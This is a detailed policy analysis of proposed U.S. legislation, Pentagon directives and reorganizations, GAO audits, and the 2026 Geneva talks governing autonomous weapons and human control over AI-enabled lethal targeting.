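The term "ultimate human responsibility" came from Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe its aim as keeping people in authority over lethal force. The committee's text defines the term as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the situation, supervise or stop the weapon, and ensure that its use is lawful.

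This is more specific than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the part about supervising and stopping applies only "when appropriate given system design." The maker of a missile that can't be recalled could argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. The Arms Control Association lists supervision, termination and manual control as things that systems must allow, but the bill requires them only "to the maximum extent practicable" and also qualifies each with the phrase about design.

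Another subsection has no such qualification. It would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, and operators to keep a means of deactivating one that does not behave as intended. Neither is possible once the enemy has jammed a drone's radio link. The first subsection might therefore let the Pentagon field a drone that keeps hunting for targets after it loses contact, but the second probably would not. Congress would need to settle this before passing the law, because jamming is the main military reason for autonomy.

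The bill also sorts weapons by risk into two levels, which it calls "levels of human judgment." Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they malfunction and would face lighter testing requirements. Level 2 covers everything riskier. The section applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, so few weapons would belong in Level 1. The levels do not specify how much a person must know or decide before an attack, an omission that was also Human Rights Watch's main complaint about the directive.

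### A weaker review of more systems

The Arms Control Association describes the bill as codifying the existing review. The bill would keep most of what officials must verify but change who verifies it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (Emil Michael's post during the Anthropic dispute), or anyone else the Secretary designated, could approve a weapon alone after consulting the Vice Chairman. The Under Secretary for Policy would lose the power to block a weapon. Hegseth could keep the rule that three officials must agree, but the law would not require it.

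In other ways the review would be stricter. It would start before prototyping, and approvals would expire after three years. Weapons that had passed the directive's review, or were exempt from it, would need a new review unless the law itself exempted them.

The review would also cover some software that the directive leaves out. AI that helps confirm a target or plan the details of a strike would need verification even if it ran in a headquarters and people made the final decision. That would probably include parts of Maven. But the drafters copied the directive's exemption for systems "that are not weapon systems," so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that headquarters software is exempt. The better reading is that it isn't, because the bill explicitly applies to targeting AI and the exemptions are for categories of autonomous weapons.

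The two risk levels fit this software badly. AI counts as Level 2 if it uses certain protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the AI's mission. The definition does not mention civilian deaths, so a program that occasionally recommended bombing a school might count as Level 1 if it otherwise did its job well.

The Senate definition could also help the developer of the tank-hunting drone from the earlier example avoid the rules for autonomous weapons, even though the drone is autonomous under the 2023 directive. Under the Senate definition, a weapon is not autonomous "solely because" it uses autonomous terminal guidance to find a "target class" that an operator chose before launch. The drafters may have wanted to protect ordinary missiles that find their target after launch. Terminal guidance usually means steering in the last part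 of the flight, so an hour's search of a valley should not qualify, but the bill does not define the term. Even if the developer avoided the rules for autonomous weapons, the drone's AI might still need verification as targeting AI.

The bill's exemption for defensive weapons is also broader than the directive's. It covers supervised weapons that attack equipment to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, but unlike the directive, it doesn't require that they defend a crewed platform or staffed installation. Exempt weapons would also be free from nearly all the new law, including its testing rules, so only the directive would still require those tests.

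### The clause on crises and wars

The Senate text has no equivalent of the Deputy Secretary's waiver. Instead, it says that nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a national security crisis, military conflict or war. The clause does not specify who decides that there is a crisis.

The new clause may be looser than the waiver, which the Pentagon must report to Congress. During a war like the one with Iran, a Secretary who relied on the clause might field a weapon before its review without notifying anyone. The clause could also mean only that officials should apply the law without causing needless delay. The Coons-Reed bill was clearer because it let one named official temporarily waive the updated legal review for a real conflict or a compelling national interest.

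The same clause calls the whole section "temporary in nature", meant to last until the technology matures enough to need less oversight. But it sets no expiry date, so the rules would probably remain in force until Congress repealed them.

### Accidents, tests and operators

The incident repository is the most useful addition. The services would have to report malfunctions, unexpected behavior and problems in how operators and machines interact. They would also have to report any case in which a weapon or targeting program selected a target its commander did not intend, even if nobody fired. The Pentagon would analyze the reports and share the lessons, as aviation safety programs do.

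Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than deaths and people may be more willing to discuss them. A repository could also help warnings like the one from Patriot's prewar tests reach the people who write the training. It would not help much if units hid their mistakes, so the bill requires a way for operators to report concerns without fear of reprisal. The public would probably see little of the information, since the usual secrecy rules would apply.

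The director of the Pentagon's operational testing office would become responsible for testing every system under the new law, regardless of how the military bought it. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restored the money, the office would have to do much more testing with far fewer people.

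Three other sections bear on problems that the accidents and experiments revealed:

- Section 1649 orders a study of whether troops lose skills when they rely on AI, which may include experiments comparing their performance with and without it.
- Section 1652 bars contracts for products that use AI unless the supplier lists their models and training data.
- Section 1653 requires exercises that assess automation bias, and reviews after an attack that can identify the people responsible for it.

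Section 1653 also requires weapons with autonomous or AI-enabled functions to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive." They would therefore have to comply with Hegseth's new text instead of the old one. But the section separately mentions appropriate human judgment and control by the human chain of command, so he could not avoid those requirements by deleting them from the directive.

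### The three bans

Section 1647 would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon already promises to keep a human in the loop, and the ban would prevent a future administration from dropping that promise on its own. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

The other two bans cover surveillance of people in the United States and lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects them to the dispute over Claude. The bans are weaker than the terms Anthropic fought for, because the bill would allow fully autonomous weapons if officials judged the human role appropriate.

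The committee also removed the Coons-Reed bill's requirement that the military get a warrant before using AI to track people in the United States. The committee's version permits any monitoring that follows applicable law. The section applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and lethal targeting AI, so its surveillance ban might not cover software that only conducts surveillance.

### The House text and the rival bills

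The House version would instead require updates to the Pentagon's policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' June article *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. This would add the force of law to what NSPM-11 already required, but it would leave most of the drafting to the Pentagon. A Secretary could comply by issuing a looser policy than the old one.

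Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is stricter than the committee's text in several ways. It covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets, and it keeps the review by three officials. It also holds a designated commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. This is the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who may be far from the attack and know little about it.

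Schiff's bill would also prohibit uncrewed weapons from selecting new targets after their communications fail. It would revive the rule that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 and extend it to autonomous weapons, so the tank-hunting drone would have to stop searching once the enemy jammed its link. This would prevent some mistaken attacks that nobody could call off, but the drone would lose much of its military value.

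Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons and in deciding whether to launch them. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, including Elissa Slotkin's.

### Would a law go out of date?

Senator Rounds's warning that AI policy can be outdated within six months is a stronger argument against a detailed law than against a directive, which the Secretary can revise alone. The three-year approvals could also be a problem for a weapon whose developers retrain its AI every month. The bill treats a "substantially similar variant" as already approved, but does not specify how similar the variant must be.

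Much of the Senate text would still apply as AI changes, though, because requirements to keep records, report accidents and train operators do not depend on a particular kind of AI. Congress also passes a defense bill every year, so it can regularly correct mistakes. The vague definitions and the clause on wars are bigger weaknesses than the risk that the rules will become obsolete.

A law could also require answers, which an individual senator cannot do. Senator Gallego's June letter asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, but Hegseth did not have to reply. The Senate text would require annual reports on the new rules until 2037 and a separate report on any weapons that make it unclear who is responsible. It sets no penalty for ignoring these requirements, so Congress would have to enforce them through hearings and the budget.

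### Where the bill stands

The Senate had not debated the committee's bill by the end of July. A vote on 14 July to move toward debate failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes it needed, and senators were still trying to bring the bill up on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House narrowly passed its own version on 22 July in a largely party-line vote, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). Both votes were on enormous bills, so they are weak evidence of how much support the rules on autonomous weapons have.

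In September, POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and conduct, expected negotiators from the two chambers to begin merging the bills. It noted that they could work from the Senate committee's text even if the full Senate never debated it. The rules could therefore become law without a separate Senate vote on them, or negotiators could drop them in private.

The two versions were still separate on 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared them. That month the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cited the Senate committee's bill for the military pay raise, which suggests that no final version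 existed. The two chambers do not appear to have published an agreed text by early December, so it is too early to know which provisions will survive.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then expires with the old Congress, and the committees would have to start again. Democrats could use a new bill to restore the warrant requirement and "continuous and rigorous" oversight, or to adopt Schiff's rule on lost communications. If the current bill passes first, they could seek the same changes in the next NDAA.

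Trump would still have to sign either bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. The new majority could hold hearings without his approval and question Pentagon officials about the directive and the weapons they have reviewed.

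## July to December 2026: what the Pentagon did with the order

While Congress worked on a law, Hegseth could have replaced the directive by signing a new one. Trump had set a deadline of 3 September 2026, but as of 5 December the Defense Department does not appear to have published an updated text.

That does not prove that no update exists, because NSPM-11 does not require Hegseth to publish it.

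### Late or secret?

The update may just be late. Even if officials had finished a draft the day Trump signed NSPM-11, under the department's normal timetables a substantive change would have taken until late October 2026 and a reissue until late January 2027. But the rulebook's faster track could have saved time, and officials may have had a head start because the Pentagon had announced an update before Trump ordered one.

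Hegseth may instead have signed a new text and kept it private. In 2023, by contrast, the department publicized its rewrite in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Secrecy would also be difficult because a directive applies to the whole department, so many people would have to keep quiet about it. Reporters obtained at least two internal Pentagon memos on drones in the second half of 2026, one of them within two days of its issue. A late update therefore seems more likely than a secret one, unless the new text is classified.

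The defense committees in Congress may know more. The department must explain any change to them within 30 days, so if Hegseth met the deadline, they should have received the explanation by early October. The law does not require anyone to publish it.

The department did finish other policies in these months. On 31 August its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed rules for developing software with AI, which took effect on 8 September, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The rules do not replace Directive 3000.09, because they cover how the department makes software, not what a weapon may attack.

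In November Hegseth issued guidance to speed up approvals for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones, then issued a corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster purchasing could affect supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base against drone swarms more than a new directive would, because those weapons are exempt from the senior review.

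If Hegseth has not replaced the 2023 text, it is still in force, because NSPM-11 ordered an update and did not repeal the directive.

### One manager for most drones

On 1 July, less than four weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, the department announced a new post, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, to oversee most of its drone programs. In the memorandum that created it, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year and that the United States had been slow to field them in large numbers.

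The manager is responsible for all uncrewed ground vehicles, all small uncrewed aircraft and almost all uncrewed vessels, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The services had been running many of these programs themselves. On 5 August the Department of the Navy (2026) announced its own equivalent manager. It said years of fragmented purchasing had slowed deliveries and made accountability unclear.

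Most of this reorganization is about buying drones, and many drones are not autonomous weapons. It is not clear how many of the manager's programs would need the senior review.

According to the Department of War (2026), the manager reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, Stephen Feinberg, who can also waive the directive's senior review. Feinberg would therefore be under pressure to deliver drones quickly while also deciding whether an urgent one could skip the review.

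This conflict is not entirely new, because Kathleen Hicks could also grant waivers when she launched Replicator. Congress must now be told of each waiver. But a Deputy Secretary who supervises the drone manager every week will hear a lot about delays and probably less about accidents the review prevented.

A single manager could also make the weapons safer. If the Army found that its drones mistook tractors for tanks, the manager could check whether the Navy had bought the same recognition software. When the post was new, though, a Pentagon spokesperson would not tell DefenseScoop whether the department had named an interim manager (*Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*).

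### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September, Hegseth announced a bigger change, a new Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities," meaning some of the powers over equipment and careers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, rather than any one type of drone. He wanted troops, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve weapons together, with money and decisions closer to frontline units.

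This approach would make the 2023 rules for modified weapons harder to apply, because engineers near the front might retrain a drone every week. Before the command starts work, an update to the rules could usefully specify how much retraining requires a new approval.

Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon had asked for $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare. The command should change how the Pentagon both tests and buys drones. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

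A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, which does not exist yet. The drone manager's office leads the project, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), which is based on a Pentagon release. Hegseth put Owen West and Max Strasiser in charge of that office. West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader, had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, had led the development of uncrewed systems for a special operations unit.

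Vincent reports that West and Strasiser answer directly to Hegseth on the project. It is unclear whether the manager's office still reports to the Deputy Secretary on everything else.

On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior Pentagon leaders a one-page memo with these deadlines:

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | The project sends the military its plans for setting up the command and directs the services to create careers in robotics |
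| 31 December 2026 | The project consults Congress on the command's powers, including its power to buy weapons |
| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon sends Trump its choice for the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | The command reaches initial operational capability, the point at which it can start doing its job |

None of the deadlines Vincent reports concerns Directive 3000.09, the senior review or testing. Other Pentagon offices are responsible for those, so the lack of deadlines does not mean the command intends to ignore them. Unlike the command, however, the new directive has no published start date.

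The start date could slip. Congress has to authorize a new combatant command, and the Senate committee's defense bill, which would create one for drones, has not become law. The Senate also has to confirm four-star officers, and Democrats will control it from January. In *Reshaping Defense*, a CSIS assessment of Hegseth's plans, Cancian (2026) expects all the initiatives to face a long process.

If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Hegseth could therefore give their team many of the intended powers before the command legally exists.

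This makes it more important to settle who checks the command's weapons. The command would help develop weapons as well as use them, so it might decide whether its own drones were exempt from the senior review. NSPM-11's first yearly review of the directive should be due around September 2027, just before the command's planned start, and would be another chance to settle this.

Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Emil Michael's office is commissioning. Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey lead it. They will not approve weapons, but Anduril makes Altius drones and could profit if the study recommends buying more autonomous weapons.

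### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Pentagon's operational testing office has been shrinking as the drone programs have grown. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its workforce and immediately drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

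The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had 173 weapon programs to oversee in 2025. Its remaining evaluators told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

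Expertise is particularly important for testing weapons that use machine learning. A drone might recognize every tank in a test because its developers trained it on pictures of the same tanks in the same desert. An evaluator who knows the technology would ask for different tanks and terrain, but one who usually works on ships or radios might not.

The evaluators also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some of the required tests. The 2023 text requires realistic testing whichever route a service takes, but an understaffed testing office is less likely to catch a service that skips some of it.

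GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in June 2026. The Arms Control Association reported a proposed two-thirds budget cut, which could shrink the office further. But Congress sets the office's budget, so the posts already lost are better evidence of weaker oversight than the proposed cut is.

### GAO's audit of responsible AI

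On 14 October, two weeks after Hegseth announced the new command, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of "Responsible AI," the Pentagon's program for putting its ethical principles into practice. A 2021 memorandum set out six broad aims, or "tenets," including oversight and monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. By April 2026, 29 of them were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

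The program was understaffed. The Pentagon had authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI Division but had filled only three by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring. The council that coordinates the program across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and no charter sets out its duties or how often it must meet.

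In August 2025 the department also moved the AI office down a level, from reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary to reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Michael's post. The AI office and the testing office both have seats on the working group that prepares cases for the senior review. If those offices are too busy to examine a weapon closely, the three senior officials may not learn about its problems.

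GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI, including software that recognizes targets automatically. All ten had taken at least one step toward governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output once it was in use.

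Six respondents had identified risks in using their AI in operations and four had not. Any software that identifies targets will make some mistakes, so a team that has found no risks may not have looked carefully.

How serious the answers are for weapons depends on which projects they came from. The tenets are guidance, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the memorandum containing them was not a formal department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The monitoring rules in Directive 3000.09 are binding, so a drone program with no monitoring plans would have a problem, while a headquarters program that sorts surveillance images might not. The published accounts of the survey do not link the answers to particular projects.

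The survey's ten cases also cannot represent the at least 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey ended almost ten months before Trump signed NSPM-11, so it cannot show whether the memorandum has made oversight better or worse.

The Air Force told GAO that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An Air Force weapon built on such a model might not meet the directive's requirement that relevant staff be able to audit a weapon's technology.

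Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed what "Responsible AI" means. GAO reports that under the strategy the term includes using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. This addition leaves decisions about those uses to the military rather than its suppliers, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the AI works.

### How the Pentagon replied

The Pentagon did not dispute the audit's advice. It agreed by email to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage. By 22 October it had done neither, and it did not respond to NPR's question about when it would.

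Hegseth had already complained in a January speech at SpaceX that the department worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years." This is a reasonable complaint about a review that waits months for a signature, but it does not justify the problems GAO found. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the council's long break they had run into difficulties that collaboration could have helped with. Empty posts can also slow down a new weapon, because its developers have fewer people to ask for advice and may wait longer for an answer.

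## 2013 to December 2026: the international talks on autonomous weapons

On 4 September 2026, the day after the deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva spent about 15 hours removing safeguards from a draft international text on autonomous weapons, according to a Washington Post report summarized in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Some of those safeguards resembled the Pentagon's existing rules for itself, and American diplomats had for years cited such rules when other countries asked for a treaty.

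### Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 and then set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

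In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles that the group had drafted. The principles confirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also review new weapons for legality and guard against hacking and theft. But the principles don't specify how much control a person must have over an attack, which is probably why countries that disagreed about a treaty could all accept them.

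The parties gave the group a more definite task in 2023. It had until the end of 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the mandate postponed the main dispute. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it after each session.

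The other forum is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. Its resolutions on these weapons are not binding, but a majority could start treaty negotiations over the objections of Russia or the United States, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Assembly also includes the dozens of UN members that have not joined the CCW.

| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining | U.S. vote |
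|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views, and the 2024 one set up consultations in New York. The 2025 resolution urged the Geneva group to finish its text with a view to future negotiations. None of the three started treaty negotiations.

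The United States switched to voting against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons six months before Trump signed NSPM-11. That autumn, it told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the Geneva group was "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons. A preference for Geneva could explain a vote against resolutions in New York, but the United States had voted for the two earlier ones.

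In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, when it was clear that no treaty would be ready in time, now asking states to start negotiating one.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or acceptably and regulate the rest. The regulations might limit where a weapon can search, for how long and for what kinds of targets.

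States disagree less about the two-tier structure than about whether to ban anything that is currently legal and whether the result should be binding. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other allies submitted draft articles in Geneva that also contained prohibitions and other measures, but based them on existing law. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, so a ban on it would mostly repeat what the law of war requires.

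In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for two additions to the Geneva draft that would go beyond existing law.

It would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It doubts that such weapons could be used in any realistic battle without a significant risk of violating the law, because they could attack wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

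It would also limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus may be a lawful target while carrying them, but it could be back on its ordinary route by the time a drone finds it. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between the drone's launch and the strike.

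The ICRC's two additions could therefore still allow the tank-hunting drone from the earlier examples, but they would not allow it to hunt infantry, or pickup trucks that fighters sometimes use. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the drone could hunt both if it passed the senior review and the attacks were lawful.

UN human rights chief Volker Türk wants a similar ban on weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The words "in practice" would cover a drone officially meant to attack only vehicles if a unit sent it after vehicles full of people. They might also cover nearly every attack on a crewed tank, so a treaty would have to define them more carefully.

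### What meaningful human control would add

Many of the countries and campaigners who want a treaty would base its rules on "meaningful human control." The British group Article 36 popularized the term in 2013, and supporters of the term still do not agree on a definition. A few want a person to approve each attack. Most would require only that the person using the weapon understand it, know the area well enough to foresee what it will attack, and be able to step in if something goes wrong.

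This overlaps with the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." The 2023 directive also requires limits on time and area, trained operators and understandable controls. But meaningful human control would go further in three ways.

A treaty could set a minimum level of human involvement for every weapon, whereas American officials can decide that very little is appropriate for a particular weapon.

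Control in the campaigners' sense would also have to exist during each attack, whereas the directive's central clause concerns how engineers design a weapon. A commander who launched a well-designed drone into a valley without knowing whether refugees were there would lack that control.

The most difficult requirement is the ability to intervene. The 2023 directive lets an approved drone keep searching after jamming cuts its radio link, if it stays within its limits. A strict version of meaningful human control would require the drone to stop. Ukraine and Russia jam each other's drones constantly, so this rule would hamper their armies much more than a rule on training would.

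The Geneva draft used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control," which Al-Monitor (2026) reported from the talks in March. The wording was meant as a compromise between the Americans, who prefer "judgment," and campaigners, who prefer "control." According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations, Turkey's delegate said in September that the references to judgment and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon.

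### The September text

The chair's July 2026 draft was more demanding than the 2019 principles. According to the ICRC, the draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon when its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It listed practical measures for human judgment and control, required testing in realistic and varied conditions, and called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

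Support for the chair's text had been growing for a year. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Norway, considered an earlier version good enough to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the number had risen to 76 by September 2026, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but the CCW needs all of them to agree.

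The last day of the final session went badly for these countries. The UN turned off its cameras and observers had to leave. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers in the room, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and small delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also summarizes the Post, neither government answered the newspaper's questions. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though officially it was still the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock.

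| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Geneva draft before the cuts | Geneva text after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Human judgment and control, with practical measures | Human control and judgment, as compliance with the law requires |
| Targets that AI identifies | No human review required for autonomous weapons | Human review before an attack | No such requirement |
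| Predictability and reliability | Realistic tests, and AI that is reliable in its defined uses | Both required | No reference |
| Explaining and tracing decisions | Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology | Both required | No reference |
| Design and development | Covered | Covered | No reference |
| Ethics | Binding ethical principles for AI | Users must consider ethics | No reference |

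Most of the requirements the diplomats cut are ones the Pentagon already imposes on itself. The exception is the requirement for human review of targets, which would have been stricter than American policy. ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's report, describes many of the directive's provisions as similar to the ones they cut. That is right about reliability but misleading about target review, because the directive lets an approved weapon attack targets that no person has seen.

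American diplomats have not explained why they would remove rules that their own military follows, but Turkey's statement suggests a possible reason. Turkey put on record that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as customary law, the unwritten rules that can bind countries whatever treaties they have signed. The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy, but it could not waive or rewrite a rule that other governments and courts came to treat as law.

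Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the changes could mean machines making life-and-death decisions without human control. The text was never binding, so the changes did not authorize any weapon, but they removed useful wording from the starting point for a treaty.

Before the group adopted the definition of an autonomous weapon, in den Bosch recorded that delegates should read it as depending on what a weapon can do. The group had rejected proposals to base it on what a weapon was designed to do. This is stricter than the directive, which exempts a weapon from the senior review if the military doesn't intend to use it autonomously. A drone like Anduril's Altius, whose class under the directive depends on how the military intends to use it, would be harder to exclude from the Geneva definition.

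The chair interprets a "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon does, as a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. Under this reading, a weapon that chooses among all objects in a certain class is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive has made the same distinction explicitly since 2023, so American ideas may have influenced the Geneva text even though the United States does not want it to become a treaty.

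### The November conference

The CCW's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, was to decide what to do with the text. A group of 50 countries led by Ireland wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian. France and Germany backed the plan and Britain did not. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also jointly proposed binding negotiations.

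When the conference opened, two diplomats expected difficult talks but thought a compromise was possible. One of them described options ranging from a binding agreement to a voluntary one, including a mixture of the two (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

The talks ran through the last night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again citing the Guardian, blames Russia for the failure to agree on a binding mandate. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes a Swiss report that the United States was also among the opponents. Under the consensus rule, either country's objection would have been enough to block the mandate.

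The parties agreed instead to work by consensus to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years." The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

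Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, also welcomed the result as a significant step. That description is fair, because the expert group now has to draft an instrument, whereas before it only had to formulate elements. But the draft may be a set of guidelines, and the consensus rule still lets any opponent block a treaty. The Guardian noted that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers dates from 1995, and a later protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions.

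The number of countries that support a treaty depends on how support is measured. In September, 76 countries were ready to negotiate on the chair's text. In November, nearly 100 spoke in favor of negotiating a binding ban. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support a binding instrument in some form and about a dozen that oppose one. The opponents include several of the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

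### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the law of war was written for people who choose what to attack. It does not specify how much a commander must know before sending a machine to find targets on its own, so two lawyers could apply the same rules to the same drone and disagree. A related worry, described by In den Bosch in March, is that the law places duties on states and individuals, so it may leave gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target.

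A treaty would also be harder to change than national policy. NSPM-11 strengthens the case for a treaty because it leaves Hegseth free to delete the directive's human-judgment clause. Countries that rely on American policy for reassurance have no say in what the new version says.

A weapon is also easier to ban before armies have trained with it and companies depend on selling it. The blinding-laser ban came before any army had used such lasers widely. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not spread widely, so there may still be time to ban them.

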